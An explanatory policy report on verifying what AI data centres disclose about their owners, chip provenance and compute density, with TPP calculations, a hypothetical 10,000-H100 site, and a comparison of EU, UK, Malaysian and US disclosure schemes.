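# Verifying what data centres disclose about their owners, hardware and compute density

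## What could a data centre be made to disclose beyond its customers?

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The most capable models need so much computing that only large, conspicuous sites can supply it, and governments that want to know about AI development have begun questioning the companies that run those sites. Most of the questions so far have been about which customers rent the computers and what they use them for. A government could also require an operator to disclose who owns and controls the site, where its chips came from, and how much computing capacity it has relative to its size and power supply. This information is harder to check than it sounds, partly because a single site often involves several companies.

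### What an AI data centre consists of

The basic component of an AI data centre is the AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which compares data centres on the ground with proposed ones in orbit, a server holds four to eight chips, a rack holds many servers, and a fast network connects the racks so that the whole site can work as one machine.

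A rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through plates mounted on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

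Epoch AI puts the full cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion and its power demand at roughly that of Seattle. Most of the money goes on machines rather than buildings. When two of the Abilene buildings were running, Epoch AI estimated that the site had cost $7.8 billion, including $5.4 billion for computing hardware. Few landlords can pay for that themselves, which is one reason the building and the chips so often belong to different companies.

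### Landlord, operator, chip owner, customer

The landlord owns the building and usually the power connection. The operator runs the data centre day to day and may own neither the building nor the chips. The chip owner buys the hardware, often with borrowed money. The customer uses the computing. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that cloud companies commonly bill for it by the GPU-hour (a GPU is the most common kind of AI chip). One company can fill all four roles, but in colocation the landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants install their own machines.

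A data centre's landlord, chip owner and users can all be different companies, as at a former coal plant on the shore of Lake Ontario. The landlord is TeraWulf, which also hosts bitcoin mining, and the tenant is Fluidstack, a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists Fluidstack as the owner of the chips, and the AI developer Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as users. Google reportedly designed some of the chips. It also guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and holds warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, a notice from Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf on the financing. A list of the site's users would therefore leave out Google, even though it has a financial interest in both the tenant and the landlord.

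Other cases are similar. At Abilene, Crusoe is the campus developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI is the user. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cloud company Lambda raised about $1 billion of private debt in August 2026 for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*, from the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), suggests asking which layer each company in a data-centre story owns, a question regulators should ask too.

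The owners, users and financial backers of a data centre are often not public. Epoch AI's database covers 96 large AI sites and names a chip owner for 86 of them, a user for 71 and financial backers for only 10. It grades each named owner and user as confident, likely or speculative. A site's location doesn't settle who runs it either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them, but that this 18% accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of value was 56%.

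### What know-your-customer checks cover

In a know-your-customer check, a supplier verifies who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Banks run these checks to keep out money launderers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving similar duties to "compute providers", its term for firms that supply computing for AI. It proposes four roles for these firms: securing the models and data on their machines, recording who uses how much computing, verifying customers' identities and activities, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

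Much of this needs no new technology, because providers already hold names, payment details, identity documents and internet addresses, and they meter the use of their hardware to bill for it. Heim and colleagues judged that customers can fake much of the identity data but can hardly alter the billing record of which machines they used and for how long. A provider therefore tends to be more certain of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer is. For the few customers large enough to train leading models, Heim and colleagues pointed to the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients. These can include intelligence reports on the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of whose names are on its register.

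In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of certain large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted.

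Even if every provider carried out these checks perfectly, they would cover only its customers and would not oblige the provider to disclose who controls it. Chip sellers can fill part of that gap, since the data centre is their customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends that exporters search corporate filings for concealed ownership before they ship. But it treats this search as a pre-sale screen rather than a way to monitor the buyer, so the search would miss any later change in the buyer's ownership or the chips' location.

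Some AI developers own their data centres, and others have close financial ties to the companies that do. Heim and colleagues argued that developers and providers in these cases have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from fast progress. They concluded that providers need oversight of their own, and suggested spot checks, a registry of chip sales and transfers, and perhaps licences. Their paper gives far less space to checking providers than to what providers can find out about their customers.

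### A site that declares 10,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, an operator tells its government that its data centre holds 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Newer chips have overtaken the H100, but analysts still use it as a standard unit of computing power. The operator rents the hall, another company owns the chips, and every customer has passed a thorough know-your-customer check.

This site is small by 2026 standards, with about 1% of the computing that Epoch AI attributes to Abilene. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) considers a server with four H100s rated at 700 watts each and two ordinary processors rated at 360 watts each, for a total of 3.52 kilowatts. The site would need 2,500 such servers, or 8.8 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. That is within the 0.5 to 20 megawatts typical of colocation sites, so the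 declaration is at least plausible.

With the customer list in hand, a regulator still could not answer three questions.

A data centre could be made to disclose who controls it. The operator might be a subsidiary of a company that could not lawfully have bought the chips itself, so an ownership disclosure would name the operator's beneficial owners and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the corporate chain. The disclosure would have to cover the landlord and the chip owner in the same way, since any of the three may be able to enter the hall, move the machines or switch off the power.

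*Did the chips arrive lawfully?* Some of the 10,000 chips might have come through a reseller who had promised the exporting country that they would stay somewhere else. Moving controlled hardware to a user or place that its export authorisation does not allow is called diversion. A supply-chain disclosure would give the chips' provenance, meaning where they were made and whose hands they passed through.

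*How much computing is really there?* The hall might hold 14,000 chips rather than the declared 10,000, which would mean the operator is hiding capacity. An export-control agency should worry more if it holds only 6,000, because the other 4,000 may have gone abroad while the records still place them in the hall. Outsiders can do little to test a chip count alone. Compute density, meaning computing capacity per unit of power, floor area or rack, ties the count to things that other people can measure. If the local utility has connected 30 megawatts to a site that should need perhaps 12, it is worth asking whether the operator plans to expand or already has undeclared machines.

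### Declarations and evidence

All three disclosures would begin as declarations, which are formal statements by an operator to an authority. Verifying a declaration means testing it against evidence from a source that the operator does not control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly warns that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside oversight.

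Whether a record counts as evidence depends on who produced it, not on its form. An operator's spreadsheet of serial numbers is part of the declaration, however detailed it is. The manufacturer's shipping record is evidence, unless the manufacturer has its own reasons to ignore a false declaration. Likewise, a utility's meter readings or a foreign company register can serve as evidence, whereas the operator's own readings and an organisation chart drawn up by its lawyers are part of the declaration.

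Outside evidence is also much more useful for some questions than for others. Chillers are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts estimate a site's capacity by combining satellite images with permits and hardware specifications. Epoch AI acknowledges that the same images may not show who owns or uses the chips. The images also give no indication of how the chips reached the building.

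An operator's declaration can be accurate and still mislead if it leaves out a second site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the work into checking that the declared uses of computing are as described and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The 10,000-chip site mostly raises problems of the first kind. Inspectors cannot rule out undeclared uses by visiting a single building, but a chip registry or a search of satellite images would help.

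### Who wants the information, and for what

Export control is the most pressing of the four purposes behind these demands. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and a violation occurs when a particular chip reaches the wrong place or user, so the supply-chain disclosure matters most. Ownership matters almost as much, especially since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that on that date a US rule tied some export licences to the computing capacity that a data centre provides to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in certain countries. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, presented the rule as a way to stop companies avoiding chip controls by renting the same computing remotely in a third country.

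Governments that want to oversee AI development, at home or abroad, care more about quantity. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, if its network was fast enough. Epoch AI puts an H100 at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the 10,000-chip site would have reached only a fifth of that threshold, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The order also covered individual training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, so it would take six times as long with 10,000. For this purpose, an error of a few hundred chips matters little compared with a hall that has several times its declared capacity.

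An international agreement on AI would also need capacity figures from every country that signed it. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Records of where chips came from would matter nearly as much as capacity figures, because counting chips as they leave the factory is one of the few ways to notice that some never reached a declared site. Such a count is at least conceivable because, according to the UN board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board also warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as location and computing capacity, can reveal strategic secrets.

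Energy and local planning are the most ordinary reasons to ask for disclosure. AI data centres used only about 1% of US electricity when Epoch AI wrote its overview, but they cluster, which can strain a regional grid. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) compared the largest operators using indicative market shares, because exact shares of data-centre capacity are not public. Planners most need to know the density of a site, specifically how much power the equipment draws per rack or per square metre. They have little use for a chip's provenance, and need to know the owner mainly so they know whom to bill or sue. Floor area alone is a poor guide to power density, because replacing ordinary racks with the same number of NVL72s raises power demand roughly tenfold but changes little on the outside of the building except the chillers.

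## What is compute density and how is it calculated?

Compute density is computing capacity divided by a measure such as power or space, but the term has no single legal meaning. An engineer may divide by megawatts, a landlord by racks, a planner by square metres and an export-control official by square millimetres of silicon. The most practical figure for capacity is total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's peak speed, because anyone with the chip's data sheet can work it out.

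### Total processing performance

The arithmetic of AI models consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, defines TPP by how many of these multiply-accumulate operations a chip could do in a second:

TPP = 2 × peak trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The 2 follows the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip's TPP is therefore its advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. In the agency's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits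 both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. According to a footnote in Manuals.plus' *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, this figure assumes sparsity, and the speed is half as high without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, so it helps only with models that contain enough zeros in the right places. The US formula excludes sparsity and so uses 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP.

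Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a 2025 US government rule, since rescinded, that gave many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, and equates that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or about 15,800 TPP per GPU.

The name "H100" also covers more than one product. The version on a plug-in card has a TPP of about 12,100, or 24% less, so an operator could truthfully declare "10,000 H100s" and have almost a quarter less computing performance than that suggests.

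The TPP of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU is harder to calculate because Nvidia lists two 4-bit speeds for it: 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a finished model). The training speed gives a TPP of 140,000. The 8-bit speed gives the same TPP, at 17,500 trillion operations per second per chip, based on Nvidia's total for 40,000 chips. The inference speed would give 200,000, but only if BIS accepted that it was reached without sparsity. The safer figure is 140,000, nearly nine times the H100's.

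### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

According to Morrison Foerster, the US rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12,000,000 TPP provided to the companies it covers. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that threshold. At 880 watts per chip, as in the four-chip server described earlier, they would draw about 0.7 megawatts, or roughly 0.9 with cooling, storage and networking.

With Rubin GPUs, 86 chips would be enough to cross the threshold. Nvidia plans on 40,000 of them in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including its share of the site's other power use, so 86 would need only about 0.2 megawatts. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72. A full rack has 10.1 million TPP at the training speed on the data sheet and 14.4 million at the inference speed, so whether a single rack crosses the threshold depends on which speed is used.

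The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the computing it restricts as enough to train or run advanced models. At the threshold, that computing seems better described as enough to run them, because Heim and colleagues estimate that 758 H100s would take almost 20 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

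The hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s, which needs about 12 megawatts, has a capacity of about 158 million TPP, or 13 times the threshold.

### Four ways to divide

Capacity per megawatt is the most informative measure of density for a whole site, because power limits what an operator can run and utilities meter it. It mainly reflects how modern the chips are, but it also depends on where the power is measured. For 10,000 H100s, it is 22.6 million TPP per megawatt if only the chips' power is counted, 18 million for the servers and about 13 million for the whole site. If the operator divides by a 30-megawatt grid connection that it is not yet fully using, the figure drops to 5.3 million.

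Manufacturers often prefer to advertise tokens per second per megawatt, where a token is a fragment of text that a model processes. An Nvidia data sheet shows a tenfold gain on this measure for an eight-GPU Rubin system over its predecessor, on one model. Peak speed per chip rose only 3.5 to 5 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. A buyer may well care more about tokens, but a regulator would have to specify the model and the response speed before comparing two sites.

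A landlord can use capacity per rack to plan for heat and weight. A Rubin rack holds about 10 million TPP, while a rack with eight of the four-chip H100 servers would hold about half a million. Averages across a hall are much less useful, since many racks contain no GPUs and an operator could lower the average by adding more storage racks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists separate racks for ordinary processors, storage and network switches, and puts a GPU rack at 3.6 exaflops (an exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second). The 40-rack system in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* averages 1.5 exaflops per rack.

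Capacity per square metre also depends on which area is used. If the building is three times the size of the machine hall, using the building's area instead of the hall's cuts the density by two-thirds. Floor area is at least visible from outside, and it can show that a claim is physically implausible.

The fourth measure, performance density, is the only one that US rules define. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates it as follows:

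Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon, and the applicable area covers the processing dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Under the 2023 rule, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category whatever its density, so density matters mainly for weaker chips. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an applicable area of 300 square millimetres has a performance density of 6.7, above the 5.92 that puts it in the strictest category. If the area were 500 square millimetres, the density would be 4, which would put the chip in a second category with somewhat easier terms. At 800 square millimetres, the density would be 2.5, and the chip would fall into neither category.

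Performance density is useful for deciding which chips need a licence but not for describing a data centre, because a hall with ten H100s has the same performance density as one with 10,000.

### The same power supply with newer chips

If the operator of the 10,000-chip site replaced its H100s with Rubin GPUs, the same 12 megawatts could power 4,800 of them, at Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per chip. The site would have fewer than half as many chips but more than four times the computing capacity, and its metered power use would be the same.

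| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 140,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 86 |
| Site power for those chips | 0.9 MW | 0.2 MW |
| Chips on a 12 MW supply | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| Capacity on a 12 MW supply | 158 million TPP | 672 million TPP |
| Capacity per megawatt | 13 million TPP | 56 million TPP |

Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per chip may be too low. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the GPU alone at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which leaves little for processors, networking and cooling. Even at 3.5 kilowatts per chip, the refilled site would have three times its old capacity. An inspector can therefore work out a site's maximum capacity from a power reading only if they also know which chips are drawing the power.

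The opposite case is more worrying, because an operator could match the original 158 million TPP with about 1,130 Rubin GPUs in 16 racks, using less than 3 megawatts. It could then declare its capacity truthfully and still have 9 megawatts free for undeclared machines.

### Why peak speed overstates useful computing

TPP describes the fastest that a chip could possibly go. Real work is slower, and the gap varies with the job.

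Number formats cause part of the gap. A Rubin GPU has nearly nine times the TPP of an H100, but that ratio comes from its 4-bit and 8-bit speeds. Based on Nvidia's figures, its 16-bit speed is 4,000 trillion operations per second, only about four times the H100's. A developer who trains in 16-bit numbers would therefore get less than half the improvement that the TPP figures suggest. Sparsity can distort the figures further, because the starred speeds on the H100 data sheet assume it. An operator who copied them would double its declared capacity, perhaps by mistake.

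Memory bandwidth is often the tighter limit. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and an H100 fetches at most 3.35 terabytes per second. To sustain its peak 8-bit speed, it has to do about 590 operations on every byte it fetches. A Rubin GPU, with 22 terabytes per second, has to do about 800. Generating text for one user at a time takes far fewer operations per byte, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison with Nvidia's previous rack, puts the gain in peak speed at 1.6 to 5 times and the gain in memory bandwidth at 2.74 times. The gain a customer notices depends on what they are running.

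The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened some chip exports to China to case-by-case review, but only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Chips need a fast network to work together on one job. Training a large model requires them to exchange results constantly, so without fast links the 10,000-chip site works as 2,500 separate small computers. TPP doesn't measure the network, so the total is the same even with it unplugged. Fast links can also let two sites work as one. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator with several modest halls may therefore need to count them together.

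Whether to count chips that are broken, switched off or still in their boxes depends on the purpose of the calculation. US regulations as they stood in August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, measured the "total AI computing power" of certain pre-approved companies by the chips that they, their subsidiaries and their parents owned. That definition includes boxed chips, which makes sense for export control because they are the easiest to move. A grid planner would rather exclude them until they are plugged in.

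### What an operator should declare

Very different data centres can have the same compute density. A figure of 13 million TPP per megawatt could describe 10,000 H100s on 12 megawatts, 5,000 H100s on 6 megawatts, or 1,130 Rubin GPUs at a site with most of its power unused. Instead of a single density figure, regulators would do better to ask for the chip model, the number of chips, the network and the power supply, and to calculate whichever density they need themselves.

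The declared model has to be exact enough to distinguish the two kinds of H100. For the rest of the chip's description, the January 2026 export rule is a precedent. It requires applicants to state TPP, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of links to other chips, the memory inside the chip's package and peak power consumption. An independent US laboratory confirms the performance figures, and may test a sample from each batch to do so. A government that held such results could look up each chip's performance, so operators could not choose the most flattering figure from a data sheet. Inspectors could still run test programs on the machines, but mainly to confirm that the chips were the declared model.

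The operator should report separately how many chips it owns, how many are installed and how many are switched on. It should also state how many chips can work together on one job, how fast the links between them are, and whether the site shares work with any other site. It should give both the size of the grid connection and the actual peak power draw, and say whether the draw includes cooling.

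Operators can reasonably object that the four fields reveal much more to competitors than a ratio would, and probably more to foreign intelligence services too. An authority could partly address this by keeping the fields confidential and publishing only the density.

The main advantage of separate fields is that the authority can check them for inconsistencies. If the operator of the hypothetical site declares that 6,000 of its H100s are switched on, the whole site should draw no more than about 7 megawatts. If the utility's meter shows 12 megawatts, the authority can ask about the count, the model and the cooling in turn. If the operator had declared only a density, the authority would have nothing to compare with the meter reading.

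## What do energy, security and planning rules already make operators disclose?

Governments already collect information about data centres for reasons unrelated to export control. Energy ministries want to know how much electricity the sites use, security regulators need someone to contact when a site fails, and planners decide whether to approve new ones. They mostly ask operators for company names and megawatts. The main exceptions are a US scheme that never started and a Malaysian law that ministers are still considering.

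### The EU's energy reports

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data centres publish information. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what operators must also send to a European database. It applies to any site whose installed IT equipment has a nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and reports on the previous calendar year are now due by 15 May each year.

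Each report names the data centre's owner and operator and gives their contact details, but it doesn't have to name either company's parent or beneficial owners. At a colocation site, the company running the building has to report, and the form has no field for the tenants who own the servers. The regulation also lets that company gather its tenants' figures through an anonymous internal system. If the Lake Mariner site were in Europe, TeraWulf would probably file the report as both owner and operator. Neither Fluidstack, which owns the chips, nor Google would appear on it.

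The regulation requires operators to report computing capacity, but the measure it uses is nearly useless for AI. Operators add up their servers' scores on SERT, a benchmark that runs ordinary server workloads on processors, memory and storage. They may take these scores from a table that lists a value for each model of ordinary processor. For a server with two ordinary processors and four H100 GPUs, an operator could therefore report a score based only on the processors, even though the GPUs do nearly all the AI work. The form has no field for the make or number of AI chips.

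The European Data Centre Association's *Energy Efficiency Directive* page says that the server score is compulsory only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024, and that member states may add their own data points. A national government could therefore ask operators for their chip models without waiting for the rest of the EU.

The power and floor-area figures are more useful. Operators report the installed power demand, the area of the whole building, the area of the computer rooms and the yearly energy use of the IT equipment. An authority can use these to calculate the power density and to check the power figure against the energy figure. The servers at the hypothetical 10,000-chip site need 8.8 megawatts, so they would use about 77 gigawatt-hours if they ran at full power all year. If the operator declared 8.8 megawatts of IT equipment but 100 gigawatt-hours of IT energy, at least one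 figure would be wrong. A low energy figure proves much less, because the servers could be idle or missing.

These reports arrive too late to help an export-control agency. Chips installed in January 2026 would first show up in a report due in May 2027. If the site's power demand changed during the year, they would show up only as part of an average.

The public sees very little of this. The database publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU, and breaks the averages down by type or size only where at least three data centres fall into the category. The top size category starts at 10 megawatts, so an 11-megawatt site and a gigawatt campus are grouped together. The Commission can see every individual report, and national governments can see those from their own territory, but both must keep them confidential. The directive separately requires operators to publish their own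 information, but it exempts trade and business secrets.

A draft labelling scheme from the European Commission (2026) would reveal more about individual sites. Each data centre's label would give its name, type, operator and location, and the scheme would grade its water use from A to G. This would help anyone trying to find out who runs a particular building. But these details come from the existing reports, which do not require operators to disclose their ultimate parent or chip models, so the label could not show either.

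### The UK's planned oversight by Ofcom

The UK is treating data centres as a security problem, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put them under Ofcom, the communications regulator. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords would consider the bill again on 7 December. The bill is therefore not yet law, and its data-centre duties will also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

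As first introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) covers data centres with a "rated IT load" of at least 1 megawatt. Rated IT load means the maximum power available to the IT equipment. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a company that runs a data centre solely for its own IT. A nearly empty hall with 12 megawatts available to its equipment would therefore count as a 12-megawatt site in the UK, while the EU would normally count only the machines inside.

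Thresholds set in megawatts miss more computing with each generation of chips. The table below shows roughly how much computing would fit just under each threshold, assuming 0.88 kilowatts per H100 and a cautious 3.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU.

| Threshold | H100s just below it | Rubin GPUs just below it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 500 kW | 570 (9 million TPP) | 140 (20 million TPP) |
| UK: 1 MW | 1,140 (18 million TPP) | 285 (40 million TPP) |
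| UK, own use only: 10 MW | 11,400 (180 million TPP) | 2,860 (400 million TPP) |

With Rubin GPUs, an operator could stay out of the EU scheme and still exceed the 12 million TPP in the US rule of November 2026. In the UK, a company that ran 10,000 H100s only for its own use might not have to register if the hall could supply its equipment with less than 10 megawatts. It is less clear whether an AI developer that sells access to its models would count as using the site only for itself.

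Operators that do qualify will have to tell Ofcom very little at first. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, lists the operator's name, address, contact details and nominated representatives, plus anything else Ofcom needs to serve documents. Operators must also report significant changes to these details, but a foreign company could buy the operator's parent company without changing any of them. Ministers could add categories later through secondary legislation.

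*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Hansard, 2026) records MPs' June debate on a proposed clause that would have required a published review of foreign state ownership among regulated bodies, including a count of those that foreign states own in whole or in part. Ofcom could produce much of that count itself if operators had to register their ultimate parents.

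The bill's powers over suppliers bear more directly on hardware. It would allow the designation of "critical suppliers" to regulated companies. A memorandum from the UK government (2026) describes 64 further amendments, laid on 24 August, that introduce a framework for managing vendor risk. *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government could ban products it considers a national security risk, order companies to remove or disable them, and require companies to refer certain supplier transactions for review. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government is concerned about vendors with connections to hostile states.

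A rule about risky vendors would give Ofcom no reason to object to diverted chips, because a smuggled Nvidia chip is the same product as a lawfully exported one. The referral scheme might still help an investigator if it recorded who sold what to whom.

### Malaysia's plan to count imported chips

Malaysia is considering a law that deals with chips much more directly. Companies planning to build data centres would disclose who will operate them, where they will be, and how many GPUs they are bringing into the country, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Johari said Malaysia needed to ensure that chips under US restrictions were imported for domestic use and not for re-export. The country has controlled the movement of US-origin AI chips since 2025 and is preparing an advisory for data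 centres about companies on US blacklists, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

Malaysia's government would need to know the exact model of GPU as well as the number, because 10,000 Rubins have over ten times the TPP of 10,000 plug-in H100s. Operators would also have to disclose their power consumption, so that officials could compare it with the number of chips imported. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* finds some merit in the idea but notes that a chip's actual power use differs from its rating and that the plan lacks physical audits. Suppose an operator imported 10,000 H100s and its site draws 7 megawatts instead of the expected 12. It might have sent 4,000 of the chips abroad, or all 10,000 might be on site but underused. The operator would presumably say that business was slow. Malaysia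 also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve and don't use, so an operator giving that explanation would still have to pay for any unused capacity it had reserved.

Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that the economy ministry expects to present a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill covering energy, water and benefits to the local economy to the cabinet in 2027. Johari's disclosure rules may end up in that bill or in a separate one.

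### Planning promises and secret projects

Planning authorities have leverage before construction starts because the developer needs their permission. So far governments have mostly used it to ask for local benefits. *Data centres* (Clark, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes a voluntary Data Centre Covenant that the government published in October 2026. Developers of "strategic" sites get help towards a faster grid connection if they meet tests such as environmental standards and investment in skills. Clark also notes that a data centre's "capacity" usually means the maximum power it can draw, so a capacity figure in a planning document may not indicate anything about computing.

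Australia's government set out expectations for data-centre developers in March 2026. These are also policy, not legislation, and they don't create a register of owners or chips.

Some US states have tried to reduce secrecy around new data centres. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and may negotiate through a company whose name residents don't recognise. Google, for example, sought tax breaks in Midlothian, Texas, as Sharka LLC. Limits on such agreements can let residents find out sooner who wants to build nearby. But these limits don't by themselves require developers to file their chain of ownership, which local councils are poorly placed to investigate. They also do little to identify anyone who becomes an owner after the council has approved the project.

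### The abandoned US register of computing clusters

The United States came closest to requiring operators to disclose computing capacity directly. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

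Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed, using about 60 megawatts, or about 5,700 Rubin GPUs, using 14 to 20 megawatts. Unlike a power threshold, a fixed computing threshold therefore covers physically smaller sites as chips improve. Unlike TPP, the order's threshold did not account for bit length, so an operator that counted operations at 16-bit speed could have had twice as many H100s before it had to report.

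In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reporting under the order. The rule kept the 10<sup>20</sup> figure but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. BIS had not issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, and regular reporting never began. The register would have covered only the very largest sites, and the order did not require operators to disclose where their chips came from.

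### AI Now's proposal to name every company

The AI Now Institute, a US research group that is often critical of large technology companies, proposes in *Require Comprehensive Reporting* that every US data-centre project should name all the companies involved, whether or not it receives federal support. These include the developer, shell companies, operators or end users, and financiers. The developer would certify the list in a public database before the site opened and update it every year. Federal agencies could suspend or revoke permits if the disclosure was inadequate.

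For Lake Mariner, the list would presumably include TeraWulf, Fluidstack, Anthropic and G42. Google should be on it too, since it guarantees part of Fluidstack's lease, although it is unclear from the proposal whether a guarantor counts as a financier. The public would probably learn most from the names of the financiers, since Epoch AI could name backers for so few of the sites in its database.

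A list of names does not show who controls the site. It could include a shell company without identifying the person behind it, or a lender without mentioning that the lender can seize the chips after a default. The proposal would be stronger if each company also had to state its ultimate parent, its beneficial owners and its rights over the site. It requires monthly figures on energy and water, but no information about the number, model or origin of the chips.

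Industry has objected to narrower schemes than AI Now's. In January 2024, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, responded to the EU's plans by asking for "leniency and flexibility" on the part of the directive that covers floor area, installed power, data traffic and the amount of data stored and processed. It also wanted additional safeguards for that information.

Companies may be less worried about disclosing the names of owners and operators, because those are in a different part of the directive. Naming end users and financiers, however, would show a company's competitors who buys its computing and who lends to it. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some of AI Now's list out of the public database, but a much weaker one for withholding the information from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

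### What the authorities collect and check

| Scheme | Ownership and control | Origin of chips | Computing capacity | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports (in force) | Names of the site's owner and operator | Nothing | Power, floor area and a general server score | National and EU totals and averages |
| UK bill (in Parliament) | Operator's name and representatives | Nothing at registration; separate powers over suppliers | Power, to decide who must register | No public register in the government's outline |
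| Malaysian law (under consideration) | Name of the operator | Number of GPUs imported | Number of GPUs and power use | Undecided |
| US cluster reports (abandoned) | Company holding the cluster | Nothing | Total computing power | Reports to government |
| AI Now (proposal) | All companies in the project | Nothing | Energy use only | Public database |

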